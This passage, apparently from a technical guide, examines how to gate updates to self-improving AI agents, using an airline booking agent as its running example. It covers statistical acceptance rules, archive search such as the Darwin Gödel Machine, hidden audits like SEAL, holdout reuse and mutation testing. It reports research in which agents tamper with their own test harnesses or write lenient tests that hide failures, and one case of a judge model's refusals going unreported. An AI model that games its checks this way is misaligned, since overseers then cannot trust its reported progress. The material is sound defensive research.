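Suppose the current agent fails 30% of the time and the permitted change is 0.02. Then L must exceed 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. In 1,000 attempts scored as pass or fail, about 300 fail and 700 succeed. The permitted change could turn up to 14 of the 700 successes into failures, so the candidate must succeed on more than 14 of the 300 that failed. Its average improvement on failed tasks must therefore be more than 0.014/0.3, or about 4.7 percentage points.

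The team can only estimate these quantities from tests. The Two-Gate rule therefore requires the estimated L to reach a threshold τ and the estimated D to stay at or below δ. It also requires τ to be high enough to cover the possible errors:

τ > ε_L + (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D)

Z is the measured failure rate, and each ε is the largest likely error in one of the estimates. If the errors are 0.02 for L, 0.01 for Z and 0.04 for D, the threshold must be above 0.02 + 0.71 × 0.06, or about 0.063. That is more than four times the 0.014 needed with perfect measurement, and it corresponds to an average improvement of 21 points on failed tasks.

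A team that follows the rule has only a small, known chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The guaranteed gains also add up over successive updates if the users' tasks stay the same and the team refreshes its reference data after each adoption. This protects against the slow decline that a series of small permitted losses can cause.

The guarantee covers the average, so the rule lets gains offset losses. In the example, all 14 lost attempts could be unconfirmed cancellations. Cai and colleagues extend their analysis to separate groups of tasks, but a team would then need reliable estimates for each group. Because D counts movement in either direction, the rule can also reject an agent that only improved. A candidate that made the retained tasks 3 points more reliable on average and harmed none would exceed the limit of 0.02.

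### A ceiling on what the rule can approve

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to repair, and eventually there are too few to cover the permitted loss. The contribution L can never exceed 1 − J, the distance to a perfect score. Cai and colleagues show that the Two-Gate rule can approve a further change only if

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε is the combined error in measuring the failure rate and the retained tasks.

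Suppose every attempt scores 0 or 1, and the permitted change is again 0.02. Even with perfect measurement, nothing can pass the rule once the agent's failure rate drops to about 2%. If ε is 0.028, as with the errors in the earlier example, approvals end by the time the failure rate falls to 4.7%.

The rule can reject a candidate that would improve the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time, and a candidate halves its failures and breaks nothing. The candidate raises the success rate by 0.005, but the rule requires a gain of more than 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0198, to offset a loss that has not happened.

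Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the loss the candidate shows in testing instead of the largest loss the team allows. It counts only decreases, so improvements on retained tasks no longer work against a candidate. The candidate must still keep its losses within a limit, and its estimated gain must remain positive after allowing for error. Given the same data and limits, Measured-margin accepts every candidate that the Two-Gate rule accepts, and some others.

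For the agent at 99%, the candidate could pass if the combined allowance for error were below 0.005, but getting it that low takes a lot of testing. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed failure rate, the number of test runs any reliable method needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − J), so halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum. The number of runs they prove sufficient for Measured-margin grows faster, roughly with the square of 1/(1 − J).

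### Good candidates that a gate rejects

Requiring strong evidence can stop an agent from improving long before it reaches a ceiling. Cai and colleagues had agents rewrite their own software for data-science programming tasks, producing 288 outputs. They required a contribution of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and allowed an average change of up to 0.50 on retained ones. This is much looser than their own gain condition, which such a target would meet only if the agent failed more than 90% of the time. Even so, only two outputs passed validation on 48 tasks.

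When the researchers measured the candidates again on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each of three methods appeared to meet the target. These shares are rough, and one method's 90% interval ran from 14% to 65%. Further runs of one rejected candidate supported a gain of at least 0.0556 on those tasks. Its estimated contribution in the original validation was 0.146, but the lower end of the interval was 0.038, just short of 0.05.

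*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a gate whose rejections were mostly due to noise. When the experimenters reran an unchanged agent, it failed at least once on 25.9% of the tasks that it had previously solved at every attempt. Rejected candidates failed at about the same rate, so there was little sign that their edits had done harm. The rate for accepted updates was only 9.5%, though part of this difference may be due to selection, since a gate is more likely to accept candidates whose test runs happened to go well.

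The experimenters also ran the learning process once without enforcing the gate, but kept a simpler check on each change. The gate would have rejected two of the three changes, for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. On a separate set of tasks, all three versions scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points above the starting agent. Three changes in one run are too few to show that the gate was unnecessary, but they show that a strict rule can discard useful work when its tests are small.

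### Routes through a temporary loss

A more basic objection, which applies even if the tests are perfectly accurate, is that an agent may sometimes have to get worse before it can get better. A programmer who reorganises a program often breaks several features for a day, then finds the next ten easier to add. If a gate rejects every version that is worse than its predecessor, the agent can never improve in this way.

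The Darwin Gödel Machine is the main example. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests on programming tasks. The system started with one simple coding agent, which could edit its own code but not the language model behind it. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive of agents it had produced, had that agent modify its own code, tested the result and usually added it to the archive. High scorers with few descendants were the most likely to be chosen, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

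The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that rejected every fall in the score would have prevented both from having descendants, including the best agent.

The example is weaker than it appears. The system tested most agents on at most 60 tasks, so either dip could have been due to chance, and a rule that allowed for chance might have accepted both versions. A stricter search might also have found an equally good agent through different changes. Zhang and colleagues compared the archive with a system that kept only its latest working version, and the archive produced better agents. But the system without an archive accepted any change that left the agent able to edit code, however badly it scored, and could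 not then return to a better version. The comparison supports keeping old versions but does not show that an archive works better than a gate that rejects losses.

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts agents with lower scores into its archive, but only if their code compiles and they can still edit a codebase, since without that ability they could not modify themselves again. Zhang and colleagues checked this with ten tasks before any fuller testing.

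An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to what its descendants can do. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which bases its search on a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore remain a good starting point if the agents built from it do well.

The reply to this objection is that a team can explore an archive without deploying the agents in it. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and did not use them on real software projects, so a loss wasted only computing time. The airline could likewise keep an archive of booking agents that practise on simulated customers, including some that fail confirm-before-cancel, and deploy one only after it passes the whole required-green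 set.

This arrangement gives up part of the required-green rule by letting learning continue from versions that fail required tests, as in a repair cycle. The rule then determines only which version serves customers. The objection therefore still applies to a team that halts all learning after a failure, but it has less force against one that uses the same tests to control release.

Keeping an archive has drawbacks too. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Agents that never meet real customers can learn only from simulated ones, who may be easier to satisfy. The airline would also have to retest the best of 80 archived agents on cases not used in the search before trusting its score.

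## Who writes the tests and who sees the results

An archive search picks its best agent by score, so that agent's score is partly luck. A test suite that must pass before further learning has the same weakness, because only versions that pass are kept, and some may pass by luck. The problem gets worse if the learning agent can also write or edit the tests or study their results.

A passing test can be misleading for three reasons. If the booking agent can edit the confirm-before-cancel test, a learning cycle may make the test pass by loosening it. If the agent writes its own tests, they may contain its own mistakes. An agent that misreads "4/5" as 5 April will also write a test that expects it to cancel the April flight. Even a test that the agent can neither edit nor read becomes less useful with repeated use, because each result influences what the learning software tries next.

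### Tests the agent can change

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined released material from four self-improving systems and one automated-research system, and reports harness tampering in all five, though the amount varied widely. In the two systems with long runs, some early tampering remained in the ancestry of the final agents for dozens of iterations. Tampering can occur without the agent intending to cheat, because learning keeps changes that raise the score, including changes that make a test easier.

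The remedy is to take away the agent's permission to edit the tests. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises engineers to have its model Claude write a test that reproduces the bug, and to confirm that the test fails for the expected reason. The engineer saves the test in the project's history before asking Claude to fix the code, while an automatic rule blocks edits to test files. Without such a rule, a reviewer can reject any change that modifies a test. Anthropic calls a pass on such a test proof that the bug is gone, but this slightly overstates the result, because a pass shows only that the code now handles the cases in the test.

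A booking agent's learning software can be allowed to run the set of tests that must pass, but not to change it. The software must also be blocked from changing anything else that affects the result, including the inputs, the pass mark, the scoring program and the log that program reads.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each model started with a weak program and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The researchers evaluated the final programs on 30 complete games that the models never saw, with altered controls that could, for example, repeat the previous action.

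In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 did worse in the hidden games than a program that pressed buttons at random. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on its own tests in every game, but scored 0 in Seaquest and −21 in Pong, the lowest possible result.

The count of 15 makes the programs look somewhat worse than they were. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored −21, and random play averages −20.7, so they had never learned to play. The altered controls also explain some of the gap, since the models could not test for conditions they didn't know about. But a gate requiring a score of 0.70 on these tests would have passed all 35 programs.

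Some programs never became good, while others improved and then lost their gains. In one Breakout run, the real score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The pass rate on the model's own tests stayed near 100% throughout, so requiring those tests to pass would not have caught either drop.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules for improving the self-written tests. One let the model make its tests stricter but not weaker, and the other required each program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, both rules gave lower average scores than no rule for four of the six models compared. With three runs per model and widely varying scores, this doesn't show that the rules did harm, but there is little sign that they helped. A model can obey the first rule by adding stricter checks of something that doesn't matter, and the second by beating the trivial program while losing skills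 it already had.

A test author other than the agent may avoid the agent's mistake. Anthropic suggests having a second copy of the model, with a fresh context, do a final check so that assumptions made while writing the code do not affect the verdict. Both copies will still share any misunderstanding built into the model.

Software that specialises in writing tests also makes errors. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates a checking program for each task. On Terminal-Bench, the generated checks mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official checks more often accepted wrong ones. The generated checks had not yet been tried inside a learning loop.

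Independent tests can also omit requirements. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), coding agents produced 644 patches that passed functional tests, but 221 of them (34.3%) failed a second set of tests for constraints from code review.

### A limit on gates that use the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues give a lower bound on the errors of any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

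As before, α is the false alarm rate and β is the missed-regression rate. P₊ is the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P₋ is the distribution when it is worse. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event.

A bound like this follows from a gate's error rates. Any gate rejects the candidate on some set of results R, so its false alarm rate is P₊(R) and its missed-regression rate is 1 − P₋(R). These rates add up to 1 − [P₋(R) − P₊(R)], and the bracketed difference cannot exceed TV.

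Suppose the booking agent's own tests all pass for 95% of sound candidates and 90% of damaged ones, and nothing else the agent can see distinguishes the two groups. The total variation distance (TV) between the groups is 0.05. A gate that requires every test to pass has a false alarm rate of 5% and a missed-regression rate of 90%. These add up to 95%, the lowest total possible with the information the agent can see, so changing the pass mark can lower one error rate only by raising the other at least as much.

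Self-written tests can still be useful despite the bound. If damaged candidates passed only 20% of the time, the two error rates could add up to as little as 25%. The same math applies to a hidden test, which helps only if sound and damaged candidates get different results on it.

### A hidden audit, step by step

Guo and colleagues propose a gate called SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but a hidden audit decides whether to accept each change. One round has six steps:

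1. The agent submits a candidate program and candidate tests, and the software checks that they are valid.
2. The software runs the agent's tests and records the score, which has no effect on the decision.
3. The incumbent and the candidate both play a fixed set of hidden games. These do not overlap with the games used for learning, for the agent's tests or for the final evaluation. The incumbent's average score is b and the candidate's is c.
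4. The software calculates the permitted loss, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ is a share of the incumbent's score.
5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise, the software keeps the incumbent's program and tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the software accepted the candidate.

If ρ is 5%, δ_min is 0.5 and the incumbent scores 14, the permitted loss is 0.7 and the candidate must score at least 13.3. Each candidate is compared with the latest incumbent, so small permitted losses can add up over many rounds. It is important to keep the incumbent's tests along with its program, because the rejected candidate's tests may be easier.

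The audit takes its scores directly from the game, so it avoids a problem Wang and Qi found in one of their own gates, where a language-model judge ignored part of its instructions. A hidden audit for the booking agent could similarly take its scores from the database and the log, but one for write-final-answer would be harder to automate.

Unlike the required-green rule, SEAL never halts learning. It rejects a failed candidate and starts another round from the incumbent, so its results are about choosing which version to keep.

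### How much the hidden audit adds

On Breakout, SEAL ended with a higher average score than the ungated loop for all six models. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 7.9 to 30.0. But Guo and colleagues had not controlled how many candidates each method could try, so they ran a smaller comparison in which every method had the same number. The table gives averages over four models:

| | No gate | Gate on the agent's own tests | SEAL |
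|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Fall from best score to final score | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Candidates rejected | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

SEAL scored 7.7 points higher than having no gate, and a gate that used the agent's own tests accounted for 6.2 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the incumbent when a candidate failed a check, even one the agent had written. The remaining 1.5 points are weak evidence for the hidden audit, because Guo and colleagues call the comparison a pilot and report no spread for its results. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate on self-written tests scored slightly higher than SEAL, at 16.4 against 16.2.

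The experiments show that an agent's score on its own tests can be a very poor measure of its real performance. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that an outside check is necessary, because they don't show that a gate using the agent's own tests is much worse than a hidden audit at preventing losses.

SEAL also did better than no gate in nine of 12 combinations of four models and three other games, tied in two, and did slightly worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs stayed at −21 with or without SEAL because a gate can only preserve skills that a program already has. These comparisons did not include the gate that used the agent's own tests.

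The researchers also ran a version of SEAL that revealed the audit's numerical scores after a rejection. Five of the six models had a lower average result than when the scores were hidden, and the sixth had the same average. If revealing the scores had no effect, all five differences would be drops only about 3% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain. The largest drop, for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, was from 35.1 to 12.7, but that model's best and worst runs with hidden scores were 52 points apart.

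Even a secret audit can approve the wrong change. In a longer Breakout run with SEAL, the second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. This prevented further losses but kept a program that was probably worse than the one before it. The final score was only slightly above the 12.2 reached without a gate. Some of the fall in the real score could be chance, because it too is an average over a limited number of games.

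*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that a check has to be binding. Its gate controls when a coding agent's work counts as reviewed, tested or finished. The gate requires fresh, machine-verifiable evidence tied to the current version of the code, so a test result from before the latest edit is not enough.

The researchers injected problems into the work and counted how often the loop amplified a hidden failure, meaning the work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 trials with a simple loop and in 2 of 1,800 with the gate, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5). A loop that had a reviewer but did not enforce the review as a gate had 14 such failures.

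Huang and colleagues credit the improvement to enforcement, but by their counts the reviewer alone was associated with 17 of the 29 failures avoided, and enforcement with the other 12. Each group averaged 75 trials per task, but the trials covered only 24 tasks and one family of models, so they are weak evidence of how the gate would perform on other kinds of work.

### How a fixed test wears out

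A team can write the tests itself, lock them and hide them, and still overestimate its agent after enough rounds of testing and changing it. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains the problem with the example of machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit a model, see its score on a hidden set of cases (the holdout), adjust the model and submit again. Once they adjust the model in response to a score, it is no longer independent of those cases. Its score on them can then keep rising while its performance on new cases stays the same. Hardt warns that this can also happen with a benchmark that a company uses to check improvements before deploying them.

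Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how reusing a holdout set can inflate scores on it, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random numbers for each case and gave it one of two labels at random, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. They then used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases to find numbers that seemed correlated with the label in both sets. A predictor built from the 500 most strongly correlated numbers scored over 63% on the holdout, though its true accuracy was 50%.

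The holdout was large, but the experimenters used it both to choose the numbers and to score the result. The booking agent's learning software does something similar if it keeps the prompt edits that happen to do well on the 200 messages in route-message.

### How many cases thirty cycles need

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a testing system that calculates how large a test must be to withstand a planned number of uses. The calculation starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured success rate is likely to be from the true one:

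P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of cases, and ε is the largest acceptable error. To keep the chance of a larger error at or below δ, a team needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05, and one check needs ln(40)/0.005, or about 740 cases.

If the team chooses 30 candidates before it sees any results, it can divide the permitted 5% among them. That raises the number of cases to about 1,420.

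In a learning loop, each candidate depends on the earlier results. After 30 cycles with pass/fail feedback, there are 2³⁰ possible histories, or about a billion. For each history, the learning software would produce a particular next candidate. The team doesn't know which history will occur, so it makes the test large enough to be accurate for all of them at once:

n = ln(2 × 2³⁰/0.05) / 0.005 ≈ 4,900

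A billion histories raise the number of cases needed only about 6.6 times, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of histories. Each further cycle adds about 139 cases. Using a fresh test for every cycle would take about 42,500 cases in all. Renggli and colleagues allow for errors in one direction only, so their figures are slightly smaller: about 600 cases for one check and 4,760 for 30 cycles.

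The same method shows what different kinds of feedback cost:

| What the learning software sees | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One result, after a single check | 740 |
| No results during 30 cycles | 1,420 |
| Pass or fail for up to 30 cycles, with a new test after the first failure | 1,420 |
| Pass or fail in each of 30 cycles | 4,900 |
| The score to the nearest percentage point in each of 30 cycles | 28,400 |

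Replacing the test after its first failure saves so many cases because each check can only follow an unbroken run of passes. The ease.ml/ci system has a mode based on this idea. Keeping every result secret would save as many cases, and the system can do that by sending results to an address the developers cannot read. Results can't be kept secret this way when the test controls further learning, because the next cycle starts from whichever version was kept, which reveals the result.

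Real suites are much smaller. The 200 messages in route-message could be used to measure one router's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. After 30 cycles of pass/fail feedback, that margin would widen to about 25 points. Both figures assume that the messages are a random sample of what customers send, which hand-picked cases are not.

### How much damage reuse does in practice

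These figures are for the worst possible sequence of candidates, and ordinary reuse may do far less harm. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the website Kaggle. The public ranking used 3,600 cases and the final ranking another 8,400. They found little overfitting, and the differences between public and final scores were mostly within the range expected by chance.

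Blum and Hardt suggest that this is because people learn very little about the hidden cases if they use them only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their best one so far. The Ladder, their method for running a leaderboard, enforces this by reporting a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 90%, a submission at 90.6% is reported as 90%, and one at 91.4% as 91%.

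On a leaderboard that reports every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the error grows only with the cube root of a logarithm. The Ladder suits a gate that requires improvement, but it can't serve as a regression test alone, because it gives the same answer for a candidate that has become much worse as for one that hasn't changed.

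The protection also weakens if one competitor uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An airline would face a similar problem if it ran ten learning branches against the same hidden test and let them share what they learned.

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method compares the score on the hidden cases with the score on the training cases. Suppose the booking agent scores 90% on its training cases and the threshold is four points. If it scores 89% on the hidden cases, Thresholdout returns 90%, which reveals only that the two scores are close. If it scores 80%, Thresholdout returns that figure with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. Small random changes to the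 threshold make the results harder to exploit.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. Its budget grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden cases, so doubling the cases roughly quadruples the budget. But Thresholdout's answers can be wrong by about as much as the threshold. A four-point threshold could hide a fall from 90% to 87%, so the method is better suited to detecting overfitting than to finding small regressions.

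### Refreshing the tests

Renggli and colleagues' system, ease.ml/ci, counts how often a team has used a test and raises an alarm when the count reaches the planned number. The people who maintain the tests then supply new cases and can release the old ones to the developers as practice material. The booking agent's learning software could study the old cases freely because no decision would depend on them anymore.

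The amount of work depends on how long a person takes to grade each case. At the two seconds per label that Renggli and colleagues assume, one person could label 4,900 messages for the router in under three hours. If each closing message took two minutes to grade, 4,900 of them would take about 160 hours. A team can reduce the work by labelling only the cases where the old and new versions give different answers. Renggli and colleagues calculate that if these are at most 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels per new model are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point, at 99.99% reliability.

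Replacing cases makes scores harder to compare over time, so the team should run the current agent on both the old and new tests before switching. If it scores 96% on the old cases and 91% on the new ones, it may be overfitted to the old cases, or the new ones may be harder. Drawing both sets at random from the same month's messages would help the team tell these explanations apart. Sampling from real messages also makes hidden cases harder for a model to recognise as tests.

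Reusing a test mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. A version that fails cancel-correct-date still has a fault, however many times the team has used the test. The airline can therefore keep its tests for past bugs as a permanent visible suite and add a hidden audit that it replaces on a schedule. It also needs to recheck the scoring programs from time to time. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports 47 defects in a published collection of gates that had passed review, even though every loop in the collection was finishing with a pass.

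A hidden audit makes failures harder to investigate. If the audit halts learning, the refunds team has to read the failed conversations to find the cause, and any information they then give the learning software reveals part of the audit. The team can move those conversations to the visible suite and replace them in the audit with newly sampled ones.

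## Checking that the suite can fail

A test can be independent and freshly sampled and still miss the damage it is meant to catch. A pass is good evidence only if a damaged agent would probably have failed. Suppose one in five candidates for the booking agent is damaged. The self-written tests from the earlier example pass 95% of sound candidates and 90% of damaged ones, so 19% of the candidates that pass are still damaged, barely less than the 20% before testing.

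The team has to run a test on candidates it knows are damaged to find out how many the test lets through, because a pass alone doesn't show whether the test would catch a damaged candidate.

### Versions known to be bad

The easiest bad version to get is one the team already has. Version 18 of the booking agent cancelled flights without consent, so whenever someone changes the confirm-before-cancel test, the stored copy of that version should still fail it. An agent that does nothing is also easy to make, and it should fail any test whose task requires an action.

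*GAUGE* (2026) describes this kind of check on a gate for releases. The experimenters ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with the same prompt, and deliberately degraded four of them. Under a scoring method that used no language model, those four averaged 0.05 and the other eight averaged 0.65. A gate that does not rank the four degraded agents last is therefore faulty. But the gap is so wide that a gate could rank them correctly and still miss a fall from 0.65 to 0.55.

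### Faults introduced on purpose

Stored versions contain only faults that have already happened. In mutation testing, a tester makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and the suite "kills" a mutant by detecting the change. The mutation score is

mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it.

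For agents, Bhardwaj proposes faults such as deleting an instruction, removing a tool, swapping the language model or cutting the input short. Because an agent's behaviour varies even without a fault, he counts a mutant as killed if the test's verdict changes, if its pass rate changes by a significant and large enough amount, or if the agent's behaviour shifts in some other measurable way. For a required-green set, only a changed verdict should count, because a shift that leaves every test green does not stop the next learning cycle.

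In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several agents hand work to each other. One system serves airline customers, with an agent that routes requests, another that answers questions and a third that changes seats. A typical mutant lets the question-answering agent change seats, which the original forbids. The researchers ran each test three times and used the majority result.

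A suite modelled on developers' smoke tests caught every mutant in which an agent had lost a tool it needed, because such an agent fails ordinary requests. It caught only 38% of those in which an agent had lost its instructions, and 28% of those in which a restriction had disappeared. It caught 56% of the mutants that could make a forbidden tool call succeed. An agent that gains a forbidden power still handles ordinary requests as before, so a suite has to include requests for the forbidden action to find this fault reliably.

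The researchers' own suite did this for every restriction and killed every mutant, but only because they had left out mutants that none of its tests could detect. The figures for the smoke tests are probably also too high, because any departure from the original's behaviour counted as a kill, and an ordinary test with a pass mark would let some through.

Mutants also show why a suite needs separate results for each segment. As *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) points out, a fault can lower the score only on the cases it reaches. The booking agent's suite has 560 cases, and the incumbent passes 48 of the 50 for tool calls. A mutant that broke every tool call would lower the overall pass rate by 48/560, or 8.6 percentage points. A gate that acted only on a ten-point fall would let the mutant through, even though passes in the make-tool-calls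 segment would drop from 48 to zero.

A language model can help by writing mutants that are harder to kill. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a method in which the model is given a program and its existing tests and prompted to write a subtle fault. If the mutant passes those tests but fails a larger set, the team knows what kind of test is missing.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. Testing twenty mutants of the booking agent would take 11,200 runs of the suite's cases, so the team should do this when it changes the suite and not in every learning cycle.

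### One fault in the booking agent

Suppose the team takes the current version and deletes the line in its prompt that says to ask before every cancellation. The results should look like this:

| Test | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| confirm-before-cancel | Red | The agent cancels before the customer agrees |
| route-message | Green | The router does not use the deleted line |
| fetch-notes | Green | Memory retrieval does not use it either |
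| make-tool-calls | Green | The database still ends in the expected state |
| write-final-answer | Green | The test supplies tasks that are already finished |
| cancel-correct-date (end to end) | Green | The May booking is gone and the April booking remains |

Without confirm-before-cancel, this mutant would pass the whole suite, because the final database doesn't show whether the agent asked.

If confirm-before-cancel still passes, the refunds team has to read the logs. If the agent cancelled without asking, the scoring program is broken. If the agent still asked, something else may be causing it to, such as the description of the cancellation tool. The team then needs a stronger fault, such as an instruction to cancel as soon as a customer mentions cancelling.

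Rare lapses are harder to catch. A mutant that skipped the question in 1% of runs would pass all 200 independent runs 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

### A gate that always gave the same score

When a language model does the scoring, the team can also remove the property the model is supposed to judge and see whether the score changes. Wang and Qi used this check on a gate in their own platform and found that the gate was not applying half of its instructions.

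The gate controls whether the platform may use a set of examples to fine-tune a model. The examples come from a few "seed" tasks, and a language-model judge scores their diversity from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to reward a large number of different seed tasks and to penalise sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the examples. The input included the share of examples from the most common task. The team had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score.

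Wang and Qi tested 172 settings, with ten runs of each. They varied the judge model, the prompt wording, the number of seed tasks, the agent and the imbalance across four levels. Grouping settings that differed only in imbalance gave 37 configurations. In 9 of them, the judge gave the same score at all four levels. In the configuration the platform used, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them, and the platform showed no error.

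All nine failures involved the platform's usual judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested. That judge ran in 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that it caused the failures. But when all three models received identical inputs, only the two larger ones gave scores that varied with imbalance.

Even the small judge worked in some settings. With six seed tasks instead of three, its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. With a different agent, it responded to imbalance at three seed tasks but not at four, five or eight. A team that tested the gate in only one of these settings could easily have thought it was sound.

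Two cheap checks exposed the problems:

- **Delete the signal.** Wang and Qi removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt. The score stayed at 0.250, so the judge had not been using that information. The check took 40 calls.
- **Check the guarantees.** They sent requests whose answers would differ if the service ignored a particular setting. Three settings failed. In one case, the company's own gateway had been dropping the required output format from requests without reporting it.

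A more precise instruction, "if the largest seed exceeds 50%, score at most 0.10", fixed the scoring. The judge followed it in all 16 settings where the largest seed's share was above 50%. On matched inputs, it scored at most 0.10 in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the old wording. The input already contained the share as a number, so an ordinary program could have enforced this limit.

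The booking agent's team could check write-final-answer by deleting from each message the sentence that explains the outcome. The judge should then mark the messages down. The team could also reverse the meaning of an answer, as Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another small model wrote the answers, so some pairs may not have been true opposites, and a stronger judge might do better.

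A judge may also return no score. In tests described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), Claude refused to score two of six safety questions, and the original report averaged the other four without mentioning the refusals. A gate should count a missing score as a failure, as it does when a test cannot run.

### Verifier strength

A judge that responds to the right property can still make many mistakes. Wang and Qi measure verifier strength, σ, as the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference:

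σ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of attempts that both the verifier and the reference pass, and TN is the number that both fail. FP is the number that the verifier passes and the reference fails, and FN is the reverse. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If a verifier always returns the same verdict, the formula becomes 0/0, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

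The language-model judge in the airline experiment, with its 4 wrong passes and 8 wrong failures, agreed with the reference on 30 passes and 38 failures:

σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

Its accuracy was 68 out of 80, or 85%. A useless verifier can have high accuracy. If the booking agent handles 95% of conversations correctly, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate, but it misses every failure and its σ is 0.

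The mix of good and bad attempts also affects σ. With the same error rates, the airline judge's σ would be only about 0.35 if 95% of the attempts were good. Wang and Qi recommend labelling a balanced set once and scoring it again whenever the judge's model or settings change. Until then, their platform treats the judge's strength as unmeasured.

The 95% interval for the 0.70 is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00, because the 80 attempts came from only 20 tasks and all the judge's errors were on three of them.

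Two verifiers can also have similar strength but make opposite mistakes. A program that compared the agent's actions with an expected list had a σ of 0.67, but it wrongly passed 21% of bad attempts, compared with 10% for the judge. Wrong passes allow damage, so Wang and Qi suggest a separate limit on them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong passes is at most 5%, a verifier has to reject bad attempts at about 59 different tasks without a single wrong pass, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

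Wang and Qi then tested whether weaker verifiers choose worse changes. They randomly flipped the reference's verdicts to create verifiers of known strength, and had each pick one of eight versions of the airline agent. When σ was close to 0, the chosen version solved 6.7 percentage points fewer held-out tasks than the one a perfect verifier picked. The trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a similar experiment with a retail agent showed no trend. The experiment was unlikely to settle the question because the versions were so similar that even a random choice lowered the score by only 6.9 points on average. Wang and Qi estimate that it would have needed about 220 held-out tasks instead of 20.

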